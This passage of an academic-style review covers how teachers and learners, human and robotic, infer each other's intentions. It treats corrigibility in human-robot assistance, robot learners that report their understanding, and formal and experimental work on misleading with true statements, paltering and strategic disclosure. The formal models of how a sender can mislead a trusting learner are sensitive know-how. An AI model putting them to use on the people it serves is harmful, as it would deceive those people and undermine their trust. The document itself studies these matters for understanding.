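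ρ = the maximum of w\* · v, over all v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see

Here w\* is the list of true reward weights, scaled to have length 1, and v is a change in how often each feature occurs. The risk ρ is the largest effect on the true reward that a change of a given size can have when the learner cannot see that change. It is 0 if the learner can see everything that matters, and 1 if it can see nothing that matters. If the learner matches everything it can see, its performance differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their actual feature totals.

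In the row of cells, ρ is 1, because the only visible cell has a reward of 0. Teaching the learner to recognise the last cell lowers ρ to about 0.77. The learner can then tell the best policy from its mirror image, so the remaining risk overstates the danger here. In simulations, Haug and colleagues also found that learners often did well even at fairly high risk.

They propose that the teacher alternate between teaching features and giving demonstrations, each time choosing the feature that lowers the risk most. Teaching a feature might mean adding a sensor to a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. In simulations, this worked better than teaching features chosen at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner's response to every possible feature, which took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns.

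A mismatch in perception between teacher and learner does more harm when the teacher points out a feature in words than when they demonstrate it. But in the teaching game by Sumers and colleagues (2020), demonstrations were less likely than explanations to convey nuance.

### Teachers who first have to study the learner

Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows what the learner can see. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, simulated teachers that have to work this out. The learner already has a goal, to open a door of a particular colour, and needs help finding the door and its key. The teacher doesn't know which colour the learner wants, or whether the learner can see the whole grid or only a small square in front of it.

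The teacher first watches the learner in a small room and uses Bayes' rule to infer both. It then chooses a demonstration for a larger grid of nine rooms by predicting how much each possible demonstration would help this learner and subtracting a penalty that grows with the demonstration's length. Because of this penalty, showing every learner everything isn't the best strategy.

After watching a full episode, a teacher with an accurate model of the learner's behaviour did about as well as one that knew everything about the learner. For learners with a limited view, teachers that gave everyone the same demonstration did at most half as well. But a teacher that saw only the learner's first ten actions and assumed the learner was highly rational often misjudged it. Its tailored demonstrations worked less well than giving every learner the demonstration that was best on average.

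A robot's demonstrations can also teach people what it will do. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) notes that people struggle to understand complex robot policies from optimal behaviour alone. In the experiment, people learned about two simulated robots, one of which was a taxi that avoided mud and benefited from passing through recharging stations. Some participants saw the robot make wrong moves and had to correct them. Seeing these errors and explaining their own predictions in words seemed to help people remember the policy for longer. The participants knew that their task was to correct the wrong moves, so the moves did not deceive them.

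## When the learner assumes it is being taught

Someone watching a demonstration may not know whether it is meant as a lesson. A literal learner, like standard IRL, assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A pragmatic learner assumes the demonstrator chose the actions to teach it, so it also draws conclusions from what the demonstrator avoided. Since the demonstrator may be literal or pedagogic, there are four pairings, and in two of them the learner is wrong about the demonstrator.

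In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and has to work out whether the grass is off limits. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both kinds of human keep to the pavement.

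Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot gives "off limits" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, the same as under strong sampling on the two-button device. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If the human was literal, the pragmatic robot may be certain of a rule that doesn't exist. If the human was teaching, the literal robot is right to suspect a rule but less sure than it could be.

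A pragmatic learner can gain a lot when it does have a pedagogic demonstrator. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a CIRL game in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. In one case, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad, and she waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to stop expecting salad, but a pragmatic one concludes that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

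In simulations with four possible recipes and a human who made occasional mistakes, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97% of the time. A literal robot and a human who ignored the robot's inferences did so 46% of the time. When the human chose much more erratically, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. These simulated humans always taught exactly as the pragmatic robot expected.

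### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four pairings that holds for any task in which the human and robot share a payoff U. The payoff may be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the literal robot, which responds to H₀ as well as any robot can. The pedagogic human, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The pragmatic robot, R₁, is the best response to H₁. Then:

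U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

This holds even if the human is an imperfect teacher, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse for a robot that takes her actions literally.

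On the grass example, the ranking can be checked by giving the robot a penalty equal to the square of the probability it assigns to the wrong answer:

| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.250 |

The payoff matters because the robot's response has to be the best one for that payoff. If the score were the average probability the robot gives to the truth, the last two pairings would change places, with 0.67 for the literal robot and 0.75 for the pragmatic one. That score rewards exaggerated confidence, so reporting its belief honestly would no longer be the robot's best response.

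The theorem compares two mistakes, but a designer can choose only the robot, not whether people teach. The literal robot has the lower worst-case penalty, at 0.167 against 0.250 for the pragmatic robot. Given the table's penalties, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. The theorem doesn't give the actual proportion, which varies from task to task.

### Tests on human demonstrations

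Milli and Dragan then tested the four pairings on real people's demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. They took their model settings from Ho and colleagues' 2018 study. The robot had to pick the correct reward function from eight possibilities.

As the theorem predicts, the worst result came from the pragmatic robot watching people who were just doing the task. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach. The theory predicts the opposite, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers, so the people must have been teaching differently from the model.

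Perhaps some of the people asked to teach weren't teaching much. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person mixed literal and pedagogic actions in the proportion that best fitted a real participant.

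This explains only part of the result, since even at 90% the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways that harm the pragmatic robot more than the literal one.

An obvious remedy is to give the robot a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixture of literal and pedagogic actions, which predicted people's behaviour far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a model can be better for predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. In their example, three people have goal 1 and six have goal 2, and one in three from each group takes the same ambiguous action. A model that has this proportion right for both groups gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after that action. Another model wrongly assumes that two in three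 people with goal 2 take the action, so it gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3. This happens to be correct, since two of the three people who take the action have goal 2.

The wrong model succeeds here because it compensates for the robot's wrong prior, which gave the goals even odds although goal 2 was twice as common. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have reached 2/3. In practice, both the prior and the model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, and a change that improves predictions may remove an error that was cancelling out another.

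Results with human observers are less discouraging for pragmatic interpretation. Ho and colleagues (2020) found that observers were slightly more accurate when told that a demonstrator was trying to inform them, and that this gain did not differ significantly between demonstrators who were showing and those who were only doing. The instruction also made observers about 4 points more confident on a 100-point scale. So expecting a lesson did not measurably reduce people's accuracy when there wasn't one, perhaps because the instruction changed their interpretation only slightly. Ho and colleagues saw the same general pattern in their simulated observers, which they scored on the probability given to the truth about each colour. The literal robot's small advantage may therefore depend on the models' settings and on Milli and Dragan's decision to count only the robot's top guess.

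A learner could also try to detect whether someone is teaching it. Ho and colleagues' "uncertain" observer infers the demonstrator's goal and communicative intent together, and it correctly rated the showing group as more communicative. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) describes a simpler test for an artificial learner that watches a tutor pick up coloured balls, most of which are purple. The learner calculates how likely each demonstration would be if the tutor weren't trying to teach. After five unusually unlikely demonstrations in a row, it concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and becomes more inclined to treat purple balls as useless for any goal.

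### When the human cannot correct the robot

A literal learner's caution has its own drawback. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that it can leave a person with no way to change the robot's mind. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. The "wide" shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

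Let b be the robot's prior belief that the human wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, side and top are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in "wide" is:

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The formula already describes a human who never makes a mistake, so the robot can't raise its belief any further by assuming that she is more rational. In general, if the act is one of k equally good options under the true goal and one of m under the other goal, where m is at least k, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

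The ceiling is 1/2 when b is 1/3, so below that value the robot still considers "tall" more likely even after the human makes the only correct move for "wide". At b = 0.2, its belief in "wide" rises only to 1/3, and it places its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the human places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible in the short term, meaning the human can't correct it.

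The ceiling applies to a single act. Each further independent act of this kind would double the odds in favour of "wide", so at b = 0.2 a literal robot would favour it after three acts. The problem arises when the robot has to act before the human can repeat herself.

### How pragmatic interpretation removes the ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac start with the literal human and the literal robot, then add a human who anticipates how that robot will respond, and a pragmatic robot that expects such a human. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced one loses 1. Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal robot is somewhat erratic, choosing each placement with probability proportional to exp(expected reward). After a block at the side it adds another at the side 34% of the time, and after a block on top it adds another on top 12% of the time. The human can then expect these rewards:

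| Human wants | If she places her block at the side | If she places it on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who always takes the better option now places her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. A pragmatic robot that expects this becomes certain she wants the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, even if it had thought that shape very unlikely, as long as it hadn't ruled it out. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, choosing by the exp(Q/λ) rule with λ = 0.2, the robot's belief that she wants the wide shape still rises to 0.71, above the ceiling of 1/3.

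This signal exists only because the literal robot is erratic. At b = 0.2, a perfectly consistent robot would build the tall shape after either placement, so the human would have no reason to prefer one. If the robot were ten times as sensitive to reward, the advantage of placing a block on top for "tall" would shrink from 0.44 to about 0.0025. Lazarski and Fisac's proof assumes a human so rational that she acts on even the smallest difference, but real people might not notice a difference of 0.0025.

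Starting from a literal human also helps determine what each action means. Fisac and colleagues had pointed out that a human and a robot could settle on a reversed code, like the one on the two-button device. In the block game, a block at the side comes to mean "wide" because it already fits "wide" better when nobody is teaching.

Finding the best joint strategy normally requires planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough if two conditions hold:

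- **Separate signals:** no action that is best for a pedagogic human with one goal is also best for her with another goal.
- **No cost:** after any of these actions, the human and robot can still earn as much as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The human's action then reveals the goal completely, and the pair earns the most any pair could. Neither player can improve on this by changing strategy. A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. The block game meets the conditions, but the paperclip game does not, because a human with θ = 0.49 must give up 0.02 to teach.

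### Where the two papers disagree

Lazarski and Fisac present their result partly as a reply to Milli and Dragan, but it doesn't contradict the ranking theorem. Suppose one user in five wants the wide shape, the robot's prior reflects this, and nobody makes mistakes. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| Human | Robot | Users who want wide | Users who want tall | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
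| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The last column follows Milli and Dragan's ranking. They judge a robot by how well it does when its model of people is wrong, which favours the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac instead ask whether each person has some action that will get her what she wants. With the pragmatic robot, a user who wants the tall shape but gets the wide one could have got the tall one by placing her block on top. With the literal robot, a user who wants the wide shape has no action that will get it.

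The papers therefore disagree about what makes a robot safe when nobody knows whether its users are teaching. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But a robot that responds strongly to people's actions also responds to actions they didn't intend as signals, and a way to correct the robot helps only people who know they have it. Lazarski and Fisac computed their example without human participants, and the people in Milli and Dragan's data gave their demonstrations without seeing what a robot inferred from them. Neither paper tests whether people would learn to signal more clearly after seeing a pragmatic robot misunderstand them.

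### Learners that report what they have understood

Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to make robots easier to teach than to make them more pragmatic. A robot can be easier to teach if it corrects its teacher's mistaken ideas about what it knows. This takes second-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else thinks you think. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposed that a robot learner use this ability to choose its feedback, since confusing feedback can leave a teacher with false beliefs about the learner.

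Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, tested the idea with a card-sorting game. A teacher knows a rule such as "red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either", and teaches it by placing cards. Teachers tend to keep placing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would show that shape or number doesn't matter. The learner compares the teacher's choices with models of several kinds of teacher, including biased ones, to estimate what the teacher thinks the learner knows. If that estimate differs enough from what the learner actually knows, it makes an "understanding statement". For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that the rule could still involve shape.

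Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners could report only how confident they were about some part of the rule. To keep the comparison fair, both sometimes made two such reports at once. One learner did this when the second-order model would have made an understanding statement, and the other did it at random times.

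After two-part feedback, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the simpler learners. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But the lessons weren't significantly shorter, and people were no more confident that the learner had understood. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

A teacher's picture of the learner can also become outdated when someone else teaches the learner. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure this in bits, where each bit of information halves the remaining possibilities. If another teacher has already given the learner two bits without the first teacher's knowledge, a lesson that the first teacher expects to be worth three bits may be worth only one.

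Mirenzi and Admoni's learner can report its average belief, or it can make a "second-order" statement, the one that would most improve the teacher's understanding of the learner. A second-order statement must be consistent with what the learner believes, but the learner is now choosing evidence for its effect on the teacher. In one worked example, this statement corrects all of a two-bit error, while reporting the average belief corrects only 0.68 bits. The learner takes the teacher's lessons at face value, so any improvement comes from better-informed teaching.

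In simulations where four teachers took turns, the number of rounds needed to teach a reward function well grew in proportion to its number of features. Teachers who always knew what the learner knew needed about 0.8 rounds per feature. Teachers who knew only about their own lessons needed 1.1 rounds, or 0.95 with second-order statements. Reports of the average belief no longer helped once there were 20 features. A learner that chose its own questions needed 1.6 rounds per feature.

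The benefit was smaller with people. Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 participants to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Second-order statements brought the robot's final belief 0.30 standard deviations closer to the true goal than no statements did, and 0.24 closer than reports of the average belief did. The improvement from the participants' own lessons alone was greater with second-order statements than with no statements, but not significantly greater than with reports of the average belief.

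## Misleading with true examples

A sender who wants to keep the device's tune secret can deceive a trusting learner without lying, by pressing A as if giving a lesson and letting the learner conclude that B does nothing.

### Lying, misleading and being uninformative

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, though they disagree about the details. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, sets out the most widely accepted conditions, using the example of an estate agent showing a customer a flat. To lie, the agent must tell the customer something the agent believes is false, intending to deceive. The lie doesn't have to succeed, so an agent who makes such a claim about the quality of the parquet has lied even if the customer is a carpenter who sees through it.

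An agent deceives a customer only if the customer comes to believe something false because of evidence the agent supplied. The agent doesn't have to say anything. An inexperienced agent, for example, can deceive by dressing like an expert. The evidence can also be true, as when an agent points out how brightly the parquet shines so that the customer will wrongly think it is of high quality.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively making true statements to create a false impression. In one of its examples, a company's sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year, and someone asks the seller about next year's sales. The seller would be lying if they answered that sales will grow, and paltering if they answered that sales have grown consistently for ten years. If the other person assumes that the growth will continue and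 the seller doesn't correct this, the paper calls it lying by omission.

A sender can also be uninformative, for example by changing the subject. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, count this as a separate strategy because the receiver can't draw any conclusion from it, true or false.

A sender who knows that both buttons on the device work can lie by saying that B does nothing, mislead by pressing only A as if that showed everything the device does, or be uninformative by remarking on the colour of the box. A parent who forgets the tune may leave a child with the same false belief as the misleading sender does, but by most philosophers' definitions this isn't deception, because the parent didn't intend to mislead the child.

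### A deceiver in the teaching model

The formula for pedagogical sampling, T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α, describes a deceiver when α is negative. Ransom and colleagues set α to −1 for a sender who wants to conceal the truth. The sender is still limited to evidence that fits the true hypothesis, and so misleads without lying.

Suppose both buttons work and the learner assumes strong sampling. The learner will give the truth, h2, a probability of 1/3 after seeing A and 1 after seeing B. A deceiver with α at −1 weights each demonstration by the inverse of these numbers, which gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1. The deceiver therefore shows A three times in four, whereas a teacher with α at 1 would show it one time in four. The more the learner reads into a demonstration of A, the further apart the two senders move:

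| Learner | Belief in the truth (h2) after seeing A | How often a teacher shows A | How often a deceiver shows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes evidence at face value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Assumes strong sampling | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Expects a teacher, after one round of mutual reasoning | 1/5 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Expects an ideal teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ideal teacher never shows A when B works, and this is why A is such effective evidence for a deceiver to use.

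### How suspicion protects the learner

A learner who isn't sure what kind of sender it is facing can average over the possibilities. In Ransom and colleagues' model, the receiver's belief in a hypothesis h after evidence x is:

P(h | x) ∝ Σ P(x | h, s) × P(h) × P(s)

The sum runs over the kinds of sender, s, that the receiver considers possible. On the device, suppose the learner thinks there is a probability q that the sender always shows A, and otherwise expects an ideal teacher. The chance of seeing A is then 1 if only A works and q if both work, so with equal priors:

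P(h1 | A) = 1/(1 + q)

If both buttons work, the learner's error grows with its trust. At q = 0 it is certain of the false hypothesis that only A works. At q = 0.2 it gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.83, and at q = 1 it is back at its prior of 1/2. Suspicion can't lower the probability below 1/2, because a sender whose device had only one function would also have shown A. To find out that B works, the learner needs other evidence, such as the result of pressing B.

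This is the earlier formula for ignorant or careless teachers, 1/(2 − kw), with q equal to 1 − kw. The learner needs to know how often a sender would leave B out when it works, whatever the reason. Suspicion also makes the learner less sure of a true conclusion when the sender is honest. If the device has only one function, a learner with q at 0.2 gives that a probability of 0.83, when it could have been certain.

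A learner who sees A demonstrated can also infer something about the sender. An ideal teacher shows A only when B doesn't work, which is half the time, while the other sender always shows it. Seeing A therefore raises the learner's probability that the sender is not an ideal teacher from q to 2q/(1 + q). If q is 0.2, it rises to about 0.33.

A patient deceiver can lower the learner's suspicion by being honest first. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) presents a model, tested on data from an online experiment, in which a sender builds trust through consistently truthful signals and may exploit it later. Suppose the learner starts with q at 0.5, and the sender first demonstrates B on another device, which the learner already knows has two functions. If a teacher would always do this and a deceiver would do it half the time to seem honest, q falls to 1/3. When the sender then shows A on the device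 that matters, the learner's belief in "only A" is 0.75, compared with 0.67 without the earlier demonstration.

### Deception games

In a pilot study, Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students to imagine seven situations in which they had something to hide. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 on other games. His wife, who thinks he has overcome his gambling problem, asks whether he gambled. The students could tell the truth or choose from two lies, two uninformative statements and two misleading ones, such as mentioning only the poker winnings. They chose the truth 37% of the time, a misleading statement 37%, an uninformative one 15% and a lie 10%.

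Ransom and colleagues suggest that people avoid uninformative answers because these arouse suspicion. If a man responds to his wife's question by asking where they should go for dinner, she will probably suspect that he is hiding something. But a misleading answer has to contain some truth, which a suspicious listener can use.

To study this trade-off, the researchers designed a game in which a pirate knows which of four treasure maps is genuine and must give an explorer a hint. The pirate can mark only places that really contain treasure, so lying is impossible. A helpful hint fits only the genuine map, and an uninformative one fits all four. A misleading hint closely resembles one of the false maps but also fits the genuine one, and it may rule out none, one or two of the maps.

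A simple calculation shows when the pirate should mislead the explorer. Suppose a trusting explorer always picks the false map that the misleading hint resembles, while a suspicious explorer picks at random from the maps that remain possible. After an uninformative hint, either explorer has a 1/4 chance of finding the genuine map. If the misleading hint rules out two maps, the suspicious explorer's chance rises to 1/2, so the pirate should mislead only if the explorer is more likely than not to be trusting. If it rules out one map, the probability that the explorer is trusting needs to exceed only 1/4. If it rules out none, misleading can't raise the explorer's chance above 1/4.

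In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, as the calculation suggests they should. To vary suspicion, the experimenters said the hint would come from a random member of a crew of six, and that the explorer knew how many were deceivers. Changing this number from one to five had no detectable effect on the pirates' choices.

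In the second experiment, Ransom and colleagues stated the explorer's expectations outright, and suspicion then affected people's choices. The 76 people whose data they analysed misled far more often when the explorer expected a teammate's hint than when the explorer expected an opponent's. People seem to exploit trust when it is obvious, but they do not seem to use a crew's make-up to work out how much trust to expect. The uninformative option was the most popular in both experiments, unlike in the pilot.

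In a doctoral thesis, *What lies behind the data?*, Ransom (2019) extended the work by having 98 people play the explorer. They knew that every hint was true, but believed that some hints came from a teammate and others from an opponent. When a hint was misleading, expecting an opponent cut the rate at which they chose the false map over the genuine one to about a fifth.

People who expected a teammate also read too much into uninformative hints, which ruled out nothing. Distrust cut the rate at which they chose the false map over the genuine one to about a third. In half of the map sets, the false map was also the smallest one that fitted the uninformative hint, so a learner who assumes strong sampling would favour it. According to Ransom's models, uninformative hints were therefore the best way to hide the truth even from a trusting explorer, which may be why the pirates chose them so often.

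Real explorers were less gullible than an ideal trusting learner. Even when they thought a teammate had sent the misleading hint, they chose a map other than the false one the sender intended more than a quarter of the time. The models that best fitted the explorers who expected a teammate assumed either strong sampling or a single step of reasoning about the sender. A model of explorers who take hints at face value fitted less well, and a model with unlimited mutual reasoning fitted worst. Ransom also found signs that some people adjusted to the situation and the hint, which made them easier to mislead, while others were equally cautious throughout.

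These games don't show whether people would rather mislead than lie, because the rules forbade lying. *To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011) used a version of the rectangle game in which the informant, who marked the points, could label them falsely. The learner had five chances per rectangle to ask for a hint or test a point directly, and knew that the informant might be helpful or deceptive. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the researchers analysed 26 pairs with a helpful informant and 26 with a deceptive one.

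Deceptive informants lied in 41% of their hints. Another 31% were true but evasive, marking points well outside the rectangle. Helpful informants gave such hints 10% of the time. Montague and colleagues conclude that deceivers prefer misleading to lying, but this holds only if all of the deceivers' correctly labelled hints count as misleading, when some were useful. Learners made more errors when a larger share of the hints were lies, but their errors were not significantly related to the share of evasive hints. The best predictor of a learner's accuracy was the number of hints that marked the rectangle's inside corners, which are the points a good teacher would choose.

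Learners checked only about 28% of hints from helpful informants and 29% from deceptive ones, and more than a third of learners never checked any. They could still tell the informants apart, rating helpful ones 16.6 on average and deceptive ones 9.5 on a scale from 1 (extremely deceptive) to 21 (extremely helpful). Learners who hadn't checked any hints made a similar distinction. They may have noticed that the deceivers' hints were not the ones a helpful informant would have given. Montague and colleagues suggest that a detective could do the same with a suspect who never lies, by comparing the testimony with what would have helped the investigation most.

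### Why people prefer misleading to lying

People who want to deceive will often accept a smaller chance of success to avoid lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. One group could either admit the problem or lie by saying there had never been any. The other could either admit it or palter, which means to mislead with true statements, by replying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble on a freezing day last week. Sellers had a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus if they told the truth, 60% if they paltered, and 80% if they lied. Of those who could lie, 55% did, compared with 71% of those who could palter. People also rated paltering as more ethical than lying, at 4.05 compared with 2.12 on a scale of 1 to 7.

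Experienced negotiators make a similar distinction. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered (misled people with true statements) in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. About a third considered their paltering honest, but only 5% considered their lies honest. These rates are self-reported, so the true rates may be higher.

In a face-to-face negotiation with 80 students and in later experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, could win a negotiator a better deal. But it also made the two sides more likely to fail to agree, and people who discovered it judged the palterer about as harshly as a liar. People judged a misleading truth more severely when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it.

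In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) investigated the reasons for the preference in three experiments with 3,615 people. The sender knew that the correct answer was "blue" but earned more if the receiver chose "red". Each sender could either tell the truth or use one particular kind of deception, which was a direct lie, a partial truth, silence or a claim not to know. Senders used the direct lie less often than the partial truth or silence, even though they expected lies to work at least as well.

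The gap narrowed when senders knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, which suggests that senders prefer evasion partly because they can deny it. But they still chose partial truths more often than lies, so they also seem to dislike the act of saying something false. Alempaki and colleagues therefore distinguish four sources of discomfort: causing a false belief, saying something false, harming the receiver and looking dishonest. Someone who misleads with the truth avoids the discomfort of saying something false and may feel less discomfort about harming the receiver and looking dishonest.

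### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently explained how a sceptical receiver can get the truth out of a reluctant sender. Their argument applies when the sender can prove facts but can't fake them. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it to a buyer or keep quiet. If buyers took silence to mean an average quality of 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would prove it. The remaining sellers would average 2, so a seller with a 3 would do better by proving it too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would also prove it. In the end buyers take silence to mean a 1, so they can work out every seller's quality.

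This works only if senders can prove the facts that favour them. A salesperson who wants customers to believe that a device has two functions, A and B, can prove that B works by pressing it, so a customer who sees only A can conclude that B doesn't work. But a sender who wants people to believe that the device has only one function can't prove that B doesn't work by demonstrating A. An honest sender and one hiding that B works would both show only A, so a sceptical learner still puts the probability that B works at 1/2.

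The result changes if senders may also press a button that does nothing. An honest sender can then press B to show the learner that it does nothing, so a sender who avoids pressing B reveals that it plays a tune. A suspicious learner may therefore gain more by asking for a particular demonstration than by giving less weight to the one the sender chose.

Scepticism also works less well if the sender may never have discovered B. The argument assumes that senders decide what to reveal after learning the facts, so it doesn't directly apply to a sender who can commit in advance to a known selection policy.

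Experiments suggest that people are often not sceptical enough. In a 2021 study by Jin, Luca and Martin, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but without repeated feedback many receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. In the example above, a buyer who thinks only one step ahead would guess that a silent seller has a 2, while one who reasons fully would guess 1. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* builds on this experiment and relates the mistake to the difficulty of working out what a sender would do in each possible case. It suggests that this may be easier when receivers can see which of several attributes a sender has revealed and which are hidden.

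Receivers also accept unproven statements too readily. In the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues, receivers found direct lies the most convincing, followed by partial truths, with silence and claims of ignorance the least convincing. Yet they thought senders were equally likely to deceive with each kind of message. They seem to have followed whichever message pointed most clearly to an answer.

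### Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

A sender who makes claims without proof can deceive even by telling the truth. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) describes a car dealer who earns more by selling a cheap car that is a lemon. The dealer admits this and recommends a more expensive car, expecting the customer to suspect a sales trick and buy the lemon. This trick doesn't work with a demonstration, because a learner who hears the tune knows that B works, no matter how little it trusts the sender.

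In a 2009 experiment by Sutter, about 30% of senders seemed to tell the truth in the hope that the receiver wouldn't believe it. Sutter identified them by asking what they expected the receiver to do. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues point out that the answers can be misleading, because some honest people expect others to distrust them and some deceivers hide their intentions. They therefore had senders play a second game in which the message directly determined the outcome, so distrust didn't matter. Combining the answers with the choices in both games, they estimated that 62.5% of senders had meant to deceive in the first game, compared with 49.1% by Sutter's method.

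With this kind of deception, senders' and receivers' reasoning about each other may never settle. A deceiver should lie to receivers who believe what senders say. But if receivers come to expect lies and do the opposite, the deceiver should tell the truth, which gives receivers reason to believe senders again. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, avoid this cycle by assuming that people expect their opponents to vary in how many steps ahead they think.

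On the device, the reasoning does settle, because seeing B always proves h2, whatever the deceiver intends. If the learner knows that the sender has α at −1, and they reason about each other until nothing changes, the sender shows A about 71% of the time when both buttons work. The learner's belief in "only A" after seeing A is then 0.59. It stays above 1/2 because the sender still sometimes shows B when both buttons work.

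### Separate penalties for lying and deceiving

Rules against dishonesty can punish a false statement, a false impression or both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, analyse the difference with a model that gives each its own price. A company manager, for example, reports to investors and benefits if they think well of the company. The manager chooses a report r to maximise:

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ | s))²

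Here θ is the true state of the company, s is what the manager has learned about it, and P(r) is the investors' estimate of θ after reading the report r. The distortion x comes from the language of reporting, such as an accounting rule that makes this company look better or worse than it is. The literally truthful report is therefore s + x. The manager incurs a penalty c for departing from that report, and a penalty e for leaving investors with an estimate that differs from the manager's own, E(θ | s).

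Suppose the manager knows θ exactly, and θ and x each have a variance of 1. Solving Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations for several pairs of prices gives:

| Price of lying (c) | Price of deceiving (e) | Average exaggeration in the report | Investors' remaining uncertainty about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.01% |

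*Uncertainty is the share of the original variance that remains*

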